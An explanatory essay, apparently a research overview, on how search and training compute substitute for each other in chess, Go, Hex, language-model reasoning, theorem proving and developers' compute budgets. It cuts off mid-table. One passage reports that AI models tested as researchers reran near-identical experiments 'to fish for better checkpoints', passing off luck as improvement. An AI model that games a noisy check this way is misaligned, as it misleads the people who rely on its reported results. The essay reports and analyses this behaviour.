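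The main example is a position where White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture, at 35.8%. A program that tried every legal move and checked for mate would have found the win.

| Intervention | Probability of the checkmate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 28.8% |
| Block information about White's bishop, which protects the queen on h7 | 23.4% |
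| Subtract twice the normal output of the components that carry it | 0.7% |
| Mark h7 as defended by Black's rook | 9.3% |
| Switch off the component that detects White's pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Remove the g2 pawn from the board | 91.7% |

The interventions on the bishop and the rook show that the network's choice depends on facts that decide whether the move is checkmate. The g2 pawn has nothing to do with the mate, but detecting it was enough to make the network rank a different move higher. Lin and colleagues think the network gave too much weight to defence.

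They also measured how much the network's processing of its two favourite moves overlaps. For each move they took the 100 components that affected its probability most, then divided the number that appeared in both sets by the number that appeared in either. The overlap averaged 7%, and only 1.6% in positions where the network strongly preferred one move. In those positions, switching off a component changed later components for the same move by 67% on average, but those for the other move by 1.8%.

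BT4 therefore processes candidate moves largely separately and in parallel. This is closer to search than following a single line, but it doesn't show that the network works out what would happen after each move, because it might just recognise a different pattern for each one. Lin and colleagues found another example of look-ahead like the one in the earlier study and traced more of its steps, but they haven't shown that the network follows several lines and compares the positions they lead to.

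### Is the split real?

A chess player rated around 2,000 argued on the forum LessWrong that Magnus Carlsen was so much stronger mainly because he could search much further in complex positions. The comment has since been deleted, but the exchange survives in anaguma's thread there. The pseudonymous writer gwern replied that Carlsen would also win at bullet chess, where players have almost no time to think. In December 2024 Carlsen had the world's highest ratings in both official fast formats, rapid (2,838) and blitz (2,890). Gwern also pointed to networks that play well with one evaluation, and to Jones's Hex results, which in his view show no upper bound on how strong such networks can become.

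Carlsen's results in fast games show that his advantage doesn't depend on having a lot of time. They don't clearly show whether it comes from recognition or search, because his opponents have less time too, and a player who calculates faster would also keep an advantage. Gwern's point about Hex is open to doubt, since Villalobos and Atkinson found that increasing network size alone stopped improving play about 500 Elo points short of perfect.

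One view suggested in the thread's replies is that the split reflects two real abilities of Carlsen's, better judgement of positions and better search. The Dwarkesh Podcast similarly describes search and learning from experience in AI as separate "primitives of intelligence". Searchless networks provide some evidence for this, because they fail in ways that search would prevent. Miłosz and colleagues found that the original Chessformer solved 99.9% of positions with a forced mate in one, 92.6% with a mate in three, and only 58.0% with a mate in five.

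Networks that play without search also choose worse moves in unfamiliar positions. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter network to copy Stockfish's best moves, after removing positions with unusual sets of pieces from the training data. On ordinary positions, the network always made a legal move and matched Stockfish's first choice 56% of the time. On boards with up to 15 knights, 90% of its moves were still legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice. It was also weaker than search programs at a variant of chess with shuffled starting positions. A search program applies the same procedure to unusual positions as to ordinary ones, although its evaluations may be less accurate there.

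If search and learning are separate abilities, a forecaster can test a system with and without search, see which kinds of problem it fails on, and estimate whether more training or more search would help. The results apply only to that system and task. A single rating doesn't show how performance varies by kind of problem, and the same network can find nearly every short checkmate but miss almost half of the long ones.

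Another reply in the thread treats the split as a matter of timing, so that a trained network could count as doing search whose computation happened during training and is spread over all its later uses. The 2024 Chessformer, with 6 × 10^13 evaluations behind it, fits this description well. If each move by the finished network saves a 600-node search, the network has to make about 100 billion moves to save as much search as went into its training games. The real number would be higher, because the network plays less well than the search it replaces.

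On this view, comparisons of total compute still make sense if they include the teacher's search and how often people will use the system. A forecaster can't treat a network that plays without search as evidence that its skill needed no search. Developers also can't train a network to imitate a teacher that doesn't exist yet. Ruoss and colleagues think networks trained their way are unlikely to do much better than the engine that labels their data, and training on game results has so far added fewer than 20 points beyond imitation.

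Timing can't be the only difference between searching during training and searching during the game, because Ruoss and colleagues' network, which relies on search done during training, plays 412 points below its teacher. Unlike a search during the game, which examines the position on the board, a search during training examines other positions and helps only as far as the network can generalise from them.

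The look-ahead results raise a different problem, because they suggest that search and learning aren't separate inside the network. If one evaluation already follows a line of play, then testing a raw network doesn't measure learning without search. The 2,130 Elo points that AlphaGo Zero gains from tree search measure the value of adding search around its network, not how much the network calculates on its own. A forecaster also can't assume that a system is unable to plan just because nobody built a search procedure into it.

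This objection doesn't affect exchange rates, which compare compute and performance regardless of how the network produces its answers. Forecasters can also still rely on one difference between tree search and any chess network of this kind. A 15-layer network does the same amount of work on a mate in one as on a mate in five, while a tree search can keep going until it finds the mate.

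## Does search help language models in the same way?

A language model can use more compute on a hard question than on an easy one, which the chess networks cannot do. It writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and runs its whole network once for each token. A longer answer therefore uses more compute, and so does writing many answers to the same question.

The extra compute often improves the result. But unlike Go, where the rules determine who has won, most questions people ask a language model have no rule that determines which answer is right. The model may write the right answer among a thousand wrong ones, with no way for the user to find it.

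### Which methods count as search

The simplest method is repeated sampling, which is search in the strict sense. A language model picks each token partly at random, so it gives different answers when asked the same question 100 times. Some procedure then selects one of them.

Another method is to let the model write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, say that such reasoning can be interpreted as "self-guided search", but only some of it meets the stricter definition used here. A model is searching if it tries one approach to a proof, finds a contradiction and starts again with another. When it multiplies two long numbers digit by digit, it is carrying out a calculation that doesn't fit into one run of its network, without comparing alternatives. Both kinds of reasoning use more tokens,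 so a token count doesn't measure how much search took place.

Tree search guided by a scoring model is the method most similar to AlphaZero. The program extends several partial answers, then continues from those that a trained model rates as promising. *Compile to Compress* (2026) does something similar for proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. There are endless ways to write a failed proof, but Lean's error messages fall into far fewer types. The researchers trained a value model that uses these messages to guide which attempts the program generates and repairs.

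### Finding a right answer and picking it out

Suppose a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts is right is 1 − 0.99^n.

| Samples | Chance that at least one is right |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one sample is right. On a real set of problems it rises more slowly than in the table, because the problems differ in difficulty. A problem that the model solves on 0.01% of attempts needs 10,000 samples to reach the same 63% chance of at least one right answer. Coverage can therefore keep growing as the number of samples increases by several orders of magnitude, with the extra samples solving harder problems.

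With 100 samples, though, the user has about 99 wrong answers and perhaps one right one, and must pick out the right one, a task called selection. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured coverage and selection on mathematics problems with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%. The final answer was selected without knowing which was right, either by taking the most common one or by using a reward model, a network trained to score answers. The larger of the two gains in accuracy was less than one percentage point, from 40.50% to 41.41%.

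Voting stalls because it can only solve problems on which the model's most common answer is correct, a limit that *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls the modal ceiling. If a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and its most common wrong answer 20% of the time, the vote will almost certainly be right with enough samples. If the two percentages are swapped, the vote will almost certainly be wrong, even though a single sample would be right 20% of the time. Voting is also of little use for essays or computer programs, since two good ones rarely match.

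A verifier avoids the vote by testing each candidate, but it has to be very accurate when right answers are rare. Suppose a set of software tests passes every correct program and 1% of the incorrect ones. If 1% of the model's programs are correct, the share of passing programs that are correct is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 50%.

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that some program passes the tests, but a passing program is still as likely to be wrong as right. If the tests let through 10% of incorrect programs, the chance that a passing program is correct falls to 9%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) likewise argues that the value of repeated sampling depends on a capable verifier, and notes that a verifier can also fail by rejecting correct answers.

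Trained verifiers recover only part of the gap between voting and coverage. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) drew 16 answers to each problem from small language models. Its selection method closed about 29% of the gap on an older set of hard problems, but less than 13% on a new set of 441 hard problems, where a single sample was right 24% of the time.

### How training makes longer reasoning worthwhile

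Language models did better on multi-step problems when users told them to work step by step, even before developers trained them to do so. "Reasoning models", which developers train with reinforcement learning to reason at length, began with OpenAI's o1, released in 2024. DeepSeek's R1 was among the first models with published training methods to come near the best systems.

The training needs problems with checkable answers. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, with its reasoning, and a checker gives each a reward, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In the simplest version of a common method called GRPO, the training signal for each answer is

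reward − average reward of the group.

If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25. The right answers get a signal of +0.75, which makes every token in them more likely, and the wrong ones get −0.25. The formula doesn't reward length, but if the model is right more often when it rechecks its steps, it will learn to recheck more often, and its reasoning will get longer.

This is a form of distillation. Sampling produces answers, the checker picks out those that pass, and training makes the model more likely to produce them on the first try. The signal is cruder than AlphaZero's because the reward applies to the whole answer, including any pointless steps. Copying the winners of Go games has the same problem.

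The model also has to succeed sometimes. At a success rate of 1%, 85% of groups of 16 contain no right answer, so every signal in them is zero. At one in a million, only about one group in 60,000 would contain one. How much a model can gain from this training therefore depends on what it learned before.

Learning largely determines how much a long chain of reasoning helps. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimates that on some science and mathematics benchmarks, a model that doesn't reason would need about ten times the training compute to score as well as a similar model that does.

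Dionisopoulos and colleagues studied this process in chess, where an engine can grade every move. They trained a general language model with 7 billion parameters on various kinds of chess data, then applied reinforcement learning. One version first learned to name the best move immediately. It became one of the strongest, but the reasoning it wrote was often inconsistent with the move it chose. Another version first learned to predict the best line of play, four to six moves long counting both sides. It played about as well, its reasoning matched its moves, and its training was more stable.

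They also tried to teach search directly by training the model on Stockfish-style tree searches, which a program wrote out in English, including the bad lines and the reasons for dropping them. This did worse than simply showing the model good moves. The researchers suspect that the transcripts had too much repetitive wording and too few moves and evaluations. A model can evidently produce text that reads like a search while its move comes from recognition, and training on thousands of worked searches does not necessarily teach it to play well.

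### Running the same layers again

Looped models use extra compute without writing any text, by passing the network's internal values through the same middle layers several times before producing a token. The user can choose the number of loops for each problem, which seems to remove the fixed limit on how much work one evaluation can do. This isn't search in the strict sense, because the network doesn't compare candidates.

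Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, trained looped language models with 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then ran them with different numbers of loops. The gains from extra loops levelled off near the average number used in training. For one 140-million-parameter model trained with an average of eight loops, the loss (prediction error on new text) was 3.28 with one loop, 2.97 with four and 2.95 with eight. Running the main models with up to twice as many loops as in training gave almost no further improvement.

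A simple formula fits the results:

loss = floor + Z × e^(−zT/μ)

Here T is the number of loops in use, μ is the average number in training, and Z and z are fitted constants. Using more loops brings the loss closer to its floor, but lowering the floor requires training with more parameters, more data or a higher μ. A user can therefore benefit from 16 loops only if the developer trained the model with about that many.

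Loops can still replace parameters if the developer trains the model with them. A looped model with 770 million parameters scored 25.1 on a collection of language tests, against 25.5 for an ordinary model with 1.3 billion. Running the loops during training took extra compute, which offset part of the saving. These models are tiny by current standards. Other researchers have seen looped networks improve on small artificial tasks when run for more loops than in training, but Prairie and colleagues did not find that in ordinary language.

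### Exchange rates for reasoning models

Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow in a program run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated how much extra reasoning makes up for less training. The estimate is based on the number of tokens models needed to score 70% on GPQA-diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens in total, while models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million.

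The post gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but its own token counts imply less:

1,600,000 / 111,300 ≈ 14.4, and log₁₀(14.4) ≈ 1.16.

At an exchange rate of 1.4 orders of magnitude, the number of tokens would be 25 times as large, or about 2.8 million. By the published counts, a tenfold increase in training replaces a 14-fold increase in tokens, which happens to be almost exactly Jones's rate for Hex.

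The agreement is probably a coincidence, because Jones counted FLOP rather than tokens. A model with a tenth of the training compute is usually smaller, so each of its tokens takes less compute. If the developer had cut parameters and training data equally, the model would have about 3.2 times fewer parameters, and 14.4 times as many tokens would take only about 4.5 times as many FLOP. Real models don't always follow that pattern. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had nine times the training compute of gpt-oss-20b but uses only 1.4 times as many parameters for each token. At that ratio, 14.4 times as many tokens would take about 10 times as many FLOP.

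The data add further uncertainty:

- Companies rarely publish training compute, so most of the figures for closed models are estimates.
- The analysis groups models into bands, each covering a factor of 3.2 in training compute. Two models from bands that are nominally ten times apart could differ by anything from 3 to 32 times.
- It averages the ten best scores in each group, whatever the models' release dates. A recent model with better training methods may be standing in for a model with more reasoning.

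On a test of reasoning about long documents, Ruiloba Portilla finds a similar rate, with about ten times as many tokens making up for a tenfold gap in training. In both cases, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens in every period studied, and models with more training did better at any given number of tokens. The analysis covers only single answers, not repeated sampling with a verifier, which Epoch AI estimates can make up for a much larger gap in training.

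The rate also varies by task. When both gpt-oss models reasoned for longer, the larger one gained about five times as much per extra token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench. The larger model generally gained more per token on harder tests. If a well-trained model gains more from each token on hard problems, a poorly trained one falls further behind as both reason for longer. These measurements are evidence against a conclusion Ruiloba Portilla draws at one point, that reasoning substitutes for training "most effectively on harder, longer-horizon tasks".

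### Proofs that a computer can check

Among verifiers outside games, Lean is as close as any to the rules of Go. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, and checking takes so little computation that a program can test huge numbers of attempts. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues built AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems in Lean much as AlphaZero plays games (*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, 2025).

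A position in this game is the current state of the proof, which consists of what the program may assume and what it still has to show. A move is a tactic, a line of Lean code that changes the state. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs, and a tree search uses both outputs. The main difference from Go is that a tactic can split a goal into several parts, all of which need proofs. The program judges such a position by its hardest part, because proving the others isn't enough to complete the proof.

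AlphaProof couldn't learn from games against itself, so it needed problems to practise on. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical writing into 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations were inaccurate, but this mattered little because AlphaProof could still practise by trying to prove or disprove the statements as written. The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days.

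Hubert and colleagues varied the compute the trained system could use for each problem. They tested it on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

| Average compute per problem | Method | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 TPU-minutes | Tree search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
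| 12 TPU-hours | Tree search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | Training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | Training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

In the last two rows, AlphaProof generates many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on them with the same algorithm as before. This changes the network's parameters, but it counts as search, like the transient learning in the 9×9 Go program, because it is work on a single problem.

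Compute per problem rises by a factor of 360,000, or 5.6 orders of magnitude, from the first row to the last. The program solves 25 percentage points more of the IMO problems and 28 more of the Putnam problems, so each tenfold increase adds about 5 points. There is no clear sign that the gains are stopping, but the last 4 points on the IMO problems took an extra 450 TPU-days per problem.

Training made the search more effective. The final version of AlphaProof solved about 30% of the IMO problems with only 300 simulations, a level earlier versions couldn't reach even with vastly more search. Training also explains why the results were so uneven across subjects. After training on variants, AlphaProof solved 76% of number theory problems and 73% of algebra problems, but only 20% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Lean checks proofs equally well in all three subjects,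 but AlphaProof was much worse at producing proof attempts worth checking in combinatorics.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, each after two to three days of training on variants, and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. Together they scored as many points as a silver medallist. Several problems required finding an answer as well as proving it, so a language model proposed hundreds of candidates and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. This was repeated sampling, and it worked because the verifier was good enough. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Reasoning models reached a gold-medal score the following year.

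By 2026, general language models had taken over much of AlphaProof's role. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) tried to solve 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. Their most capable agent combined a language model, AlphaProof and an evolutionary search that kept and developed the best unfinished proofs. It solved nine problems, including two that had been open for 56 years, for a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

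The researchers then gave the nine Erdős problems to a much simpler agent, in which copies of the language model separately write proofs, read Lean's error messages and try again. It solved all nine, but cost more on the hardest ones. With a capable enough model and a reliable checker, the elaborate search saved money but wasn't necessary. This comparison covers only problems that the complex agent had already solved, so it doesn't show whether the simple agent would have solved different ones.

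The failed attempts show what Lean contributes. Tsoukalas and colleagues used another language model to rate unfinished proofs by how plausible, clear and new they seemed. On the unsolved problems, many of the top-rated attempts had moved the whole difficulty into one unproved step that restated the problem in other words. Others relied on invented "known results". A system whose only verifier was this trained model might have returned these attempts as proofs.

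Lean can still check only the statement it is given. For two of the Erdős problems, the agent first proved a statement that mathematicians hadn't intended, because the original wording said "density" without specifying which kind. Human experts corrected the statements, and the agent then solved those too.

### Research without a cheap check

Rybin (2026), in *Compute Allocation for AI Discovery and Search*, suggests budgeting separately for compute that runs exact tools, such as proof checkers and compilers, because a system can improve by doing more checking even if its model stays the same. In AI research, the check is an experiment. Testing a new training method takes much more compute than running an exact tool, because the researcher has to train a model and measure it, and the result partly depends on chance.

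In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether language models could do such research. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a way of improving a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared their results with a recent human method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method or had internet access.

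On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also slowed training, and adjusting for that lowered the figure to 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying techniques Sol already knew. Fable's method didn't help. The experiments cost thousands of dollars, so a lack of compute doesn't explain why Sol and Fable did worse than the agents working on Erdős problems.

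When they stopped making progress, both models reran nearly identical experiments and kept the best results. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Because of random variation, this makes a useless method look good. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, even when the change being tested does nothing. Each further attempt with a noisy verifier is another chance to mistake luck for improvement. An exact verifier avoids this problem because it rejects a wrong proof every time.

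A poor verifier is only part of the explanation. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably had the human paper in their training data, but they still didn't match its result. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method. Fable 5.1 started to implement it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Either the experiments were too noisy or the implementation was faulty, but either way the model's checks led it to reject an idea that works. The comparison is also demanding because Epoch AI chose a human method that had already succeeded, so it excludes the many ideas that human researchers tried and dropped.

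Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran similar experiments and also saw no fundamentally new method. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. Judging a noisy experiment is a skill that models learn, so further training may give them a better verifier as well as better ideas.

AI agents have done better research where experiments took little compute and success was easy to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a language model, such as deception and flattery. Public benchmarks exist for all ten, and each training run took about half an hour on one GPU. At that rate, the 3,000 GPU-hours in Epoch AI's test would be enough for 6,000 runs. The best of the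 agents' methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results.

A benchmark only approximates good behaviour, so the agents could have found methods that raised the scores without improving behaviour. Chen and colleagues checked for this by testing the methods on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, on long simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements carried over in all three cases.

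## How should a fixed amount of compute be divided?

A developer pays for training once, but somebody pays for search every time the system runs. The best balance therefore depends on how often people will use it. If T is the training compute, n the number of uses and s the inference compute per use, including any search, the total is

C = T + n × s.

The developer wants to reach a fixed level of performance with the combination of T and s that uses the least total compute. Suppose ten times more training always replaces ten times more search, which rounds off the rates measured in Hex and in reasoning models. Then T × s is constant along a curve of equal performance. Here are four points on one such curve. In the last row, each use takes 10^15 FLOP, roughly what a language model with 100 billion parameters needs to write 5,000 tokens.

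| Training (FLOP) | Compute per use (FLOP) | Total for 1,000 uses | Total for a billion uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^21 | 10^18 | 2 × 10^21 | 10^27 |
| 10^22 | 10^17 | 1.01 × 10^22 | 10^26 |
| 10^23 | 10^16 | 10^23 | 1.01 × 10^25 |
| 10^24 | 10^15 | 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 |

The first design needs the least total compute for a thousand uses, and the last needs the least for a billion. In either case, choosing the other of these two designs takes 500 times as much compute.

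At both of the cheapest points, training takes exactly as much compute as all the uses put together. To see why, consider adding 1% to the training, which allows the developer to cut search by about 1%. If the uses take more compute in total than the training did, this saves more than it costs, so the developer should keep going until the two are equal. If a tenfold increase in training replaces α orders of magnitude of search, adding 1% to training cuts search by about α%, and the balance becomes

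T = α × n × s.

Training compute should grow more slowly than the number of uses. If a system will be used a million times more, the one-for-one rate justifies a thousand times more training and a thousand times less search per use. At the Hex rate of 1.18, the figures are about 570 times more training and 1,800 times less search per use.

Large models are built to be used more than a thousand times. The same model answers everyday questions and rare, valuable ones, and a user with a valuable problem can add search to an existing model. AlphaProof's main training took about 80,000 TPU-days, so using another 500 on one Olympiad problem added less than 1% to the total. But 160 problems at that rate would take as much compute as the main training, and for that many problems, training AlphaProof further might require less compute overall.

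### The case for equal spending

In early 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Developers were training models on around 10 trillion tokens, and training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one. So a year of OpenAI's inference took about as much compute as training a model. In Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, Ege Erdil argues that we should expect the two to be roughly equal.

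Suppose a developer uses 1 zettaFLOP (10^21 FLOP) for training and 100 for inference. If the one-for-one rate holds, ten times more training compute makes up for ten times less inference compute, so the developer could use 10 for each and get the same performance with 20 zettaFLOP instead of 101. Likewise, a developer who uses far more compute for training than for inference could reduce the total by training less and using more for inference.

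Erdil then allows for other rates of exchange between training and inference. If β orders of magnitude of training replace α orders of magnitude of inference, training should get α/(α + β) of the compute. For example, a developer might have 300 zettaFLOP and be able to cut inference a hundredfold for every tenfold increase in training. The formula gives 200 to training and 100 to inference. If the developer started with 150 for each instead, raising training by 0.1 orders of magnitude and cutting inference by 0.2 would reduce the total to about 283. Starting from 200 and 100, the same change would raise the total to 315, and no other trade at this rate would lower it.

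The rule is useful because the shares change much less than the exchange rates do. The lowest exchange rate in the table below comes from *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), which looks at OpenAI's use of about ten times as much reinforcement learning for its model o3 as for o1. It estimates that this improved performance about as much as giving o1 three times more inference compute.

| Exchange | Search replaced by ten times more training | Cheapest share for training |
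| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated sampling with cheap checking | up to 100-fold | 67% |
| Hex, weak players | 40-fold | 62% |
| Hex, Jones's overall rate | 15-fold | 54% |
| Hex, strong players | 5-fold | 41% |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 to o3 | 3-fold | 33% |

The last row covers only the reinforcement learning stage, so its 33% excludes the compute for earlier training. In the other rows, each side gets between about one-third and two-thirds of the compute, even though the exchange rates range from 3-fold to 100-fold. One side would get ten times as much compute as the other only if α were above 10 or below 0.1 (with β = 1), and nobody has measured such a rate.

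A developer with a fixed amount of compute faces the reverse problem of getting the most output from it. Epoch AI models output as proportional to I × T^c, where I is total inference compute and c is the exchange rate in orders of magnitude. With T + I fixed, output is highest when T = c × I, the same division as before. If c is 1, doubling the developer's compute quadruples output, because the developer can run twice as many copies of a model that does twice as much with each unit of compute. Output can't keep quadrupling with each doubling, because more training eventually stops helping with the task.

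### Where the argument fails

If the argument fails, Erdil thinks the most likely reason is that developers run out of ways to trade between training and inference compute. Suppose the trade in the first table works only between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP of training. The best remaining design for a thousand uses would then put 99% of its compute into training, and the best for a billion uses would put 99% into inference.

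That range of one order of magnitude is realistic, because Epoch AI's comparison of techniques found that most of them cover little more than that. Equal spending is therefore a poor prediction for systems that are used extremely few or extremely many times. For systems in between, the exchange rate only has to hold near the developer's actual choice.

Erdil also assumes that developers know before training how much people will use a model. They don't, and because they contract for compute in advance, wrong forecasts are expensive. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue grew 144% while its compute costs grew 64%. In the third quarter, revenue grew 47% while compute costs grew 77%, partly because Anthropic bought $5 billion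 of short-term compute at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. A developer with such contracts can move chips between training and inference, but can't quickly change its total compute.

The calculation also treats every FLOP as equally expensive. During inference, processors often wait for data from memory, which raises the cost per FLOP, but inference happens after training, when hardware is cheaper. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reports that capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute therefore supported about 1.8 times as much of this work. If prices differ, the rule applies to money instead of FLOP. Cheaper inference then allows more search per use but doesn't change how spending is divided.

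### Planning for many samples

A developer dividing compute between training and inference must also choose the model's size. A larger model learns more from each token but uses more compute for every answer it writes. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) warns that developers can miss more efficient choices if they consider model size, training data and inference tokens separately.

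Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, put all three into one set of formulas, which they call Train-to-Test scaling laws. For a model with N parameters, D training tokens and k samples per question, the compute is

training = 6ND, and inference = 2Nk for each token position in the answer.

The 6 and the 2 are the operations per parameter for each token. The standard guide to model size, known as the Chinchilla rule, considers only training. It starts from a formula for prediction error:

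loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the floor on the loss, and A, B, a and b are constants fitted to experiments. As the compute budget 6ND grows, the loss is lowest when N and D increase at about the same rate, which in practice means keeping roughly 20 training tokens per parameter.

Roberts and colleagues add another term, G/k^g, to account for the benefit of taking more samples. If the inference budget is fixed at C, the developer can afford k = C/(2N) samples, so a larger model gets fewer. Increasing N now raises this term while reducing another, so the best model size is smaller. The training compute saved by shrinking the model goes into more data. Developers call this overtraining, meaning only that the model gets more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

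With the budgets in the main comparison, 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP for training and 2 × 10^9 for inference, the choices look like this:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 37 million | 115 billion | 3,100 | 27 |
| 455 million | 9.4 billion | 21 | 2.2 |
| 901 million | 4.7 billion | 5 | 1.1 |

Roberts and colleagues fitted the formulas to 106 snapshots of models, all with fewer than a billion parameters, and tested them on eight tasks. Small overtrained models did best on all eight. On LAMBADA, where a model must predict the last word of a passage, the best of them scored 49.9%, compared with 27.3% for the best model from the standard range of sizes and data. On simple arithmetic reasoning, the scores were 57.9% and 18.4%. Some of the other wins mean little, such as 0.14% against 0.07% on a set of easy science questions.

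A second method, which predicts accuracy directly and accounts for some questions being harder than others, recommended even more overtraining. To test the formulas on data they had not been fitted to, the researchers refitted both to the 85 standard snapshots alone and predicted the results of the overtrained ones. The loss formula was off by 2.8% and the accuracy formula by 8.4%.

The score is coverage, which in effect gives the small model 27 attempts and a perfect verifier, while the largest model gets one attempt and so doesn't need a verifier. The small model's advantage would shrink wherever the user has to pick the right answer. On five of the eight tasks, the standard model also had 901 million parameters, so it was trained on only about five tokens per parameter, a quarter of what the Chinchilla rule recommends.

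The formulas fix the training and inference budgets separately, so they show which model to build once a developer has divided compute between the two, but not how to divide it. A developer who plans more search per question should train a smaller model on more data, but not necessarily with less compute.

Roberts and colleagues trained their models further on example questions and answers for three of the tasks, in two slightly different ways, and the small overtrained models still outperformed the others in every comparison. On science exam questions, for example, they scored 66.8% against 57.6% with one of the two methods. The recommended amount of overtraining fell somewhat, which fits earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to adapt, but it stayed well above the Chinchilla rule.

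These later stages didn't include reinforcement learning, which might do little for a very small model that rarely solves hard problems. Roberts and colleagues plan to test at larger scales, but for now applying the result to large reasoning models is an extrapolation.

Developers were overtraining models before anyone published these formulas, because smaller models take less compute to run. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, or about 290 per parameter, and Google trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 8 trillion, or about 890 per parameter. These ratios are 14 and 44 times the Chinchilla recommendation.

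### Should developers spend far more on search?

A bolder argument for search, made in 2024, draws on chess. Leela Chess Zero took the computer chess championship from Stockfish in 2019, and its developers then hurried to train larger networks, but Stockfish won the title back. If better search was the reason, language model developers may be making the same mistake by concentrating on larger models. They could instead let existing models search much longer on problems such as drug discovery or AI research, and get results years before the next generation of data centers is ready.

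The chess history is weak evidence for this. In 2020 Stockfish added a small neural network for evaluating positions, so its comeback combined search with learning. Its search works well partly because each evaluation takes little computation, and a language model needs more computation to evaluate a line of reasoning.

The cost model supports part of the argument. For a rare problem of great value, adding search to an existing model takes much less compute than training a better one. Adding search is also faster, but the cost model leaves out this advantage because it has no term for time. A method that uses less compute but doesn't find a drug until 2030 would not help a patient who needs the drug this year.

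The argument is much weaker as advice for a whole company. Suppose training and inference each take one unit of compute, and every user then searches ten times longer. Total compute rises from 2 units to 11. At the one-for-one rate, the developer could reach the same performance with 6.3 units by increasing both training and search per use about 3.2-fold, so more demand for search is also a reason to train more.

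The benefit of more search also depends on the verifier. Open mathematics problems such as Erdős's fit the argument well because Lean rejects every wrong proof. AI research was also one of the argument's examples, but thousands of dollars' worth of experiments produced little in the October 2026 test of language models as AI researchers.

Training and search can grow together, as OpenAI's recent models show. Epoch AI estimates that new methods of training models to reason cut the pre-training needed for a given performance to about a tenth. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. By this estimate, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training could match GPT-4.5, which took about $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training. Reasoning models write longer answers, so some of the saving is spent on inference.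 Total development costs may not have fallen, because finding the new methods took more experiments.

### How developers divide their compute

Companies rarely publish these figures, but Epoch AI has assembled some from press reports and the stock market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The 2024 figures for OpenAI come from Epoch AI's company data and combine reported spending on training and research. The estimate for 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

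| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share |
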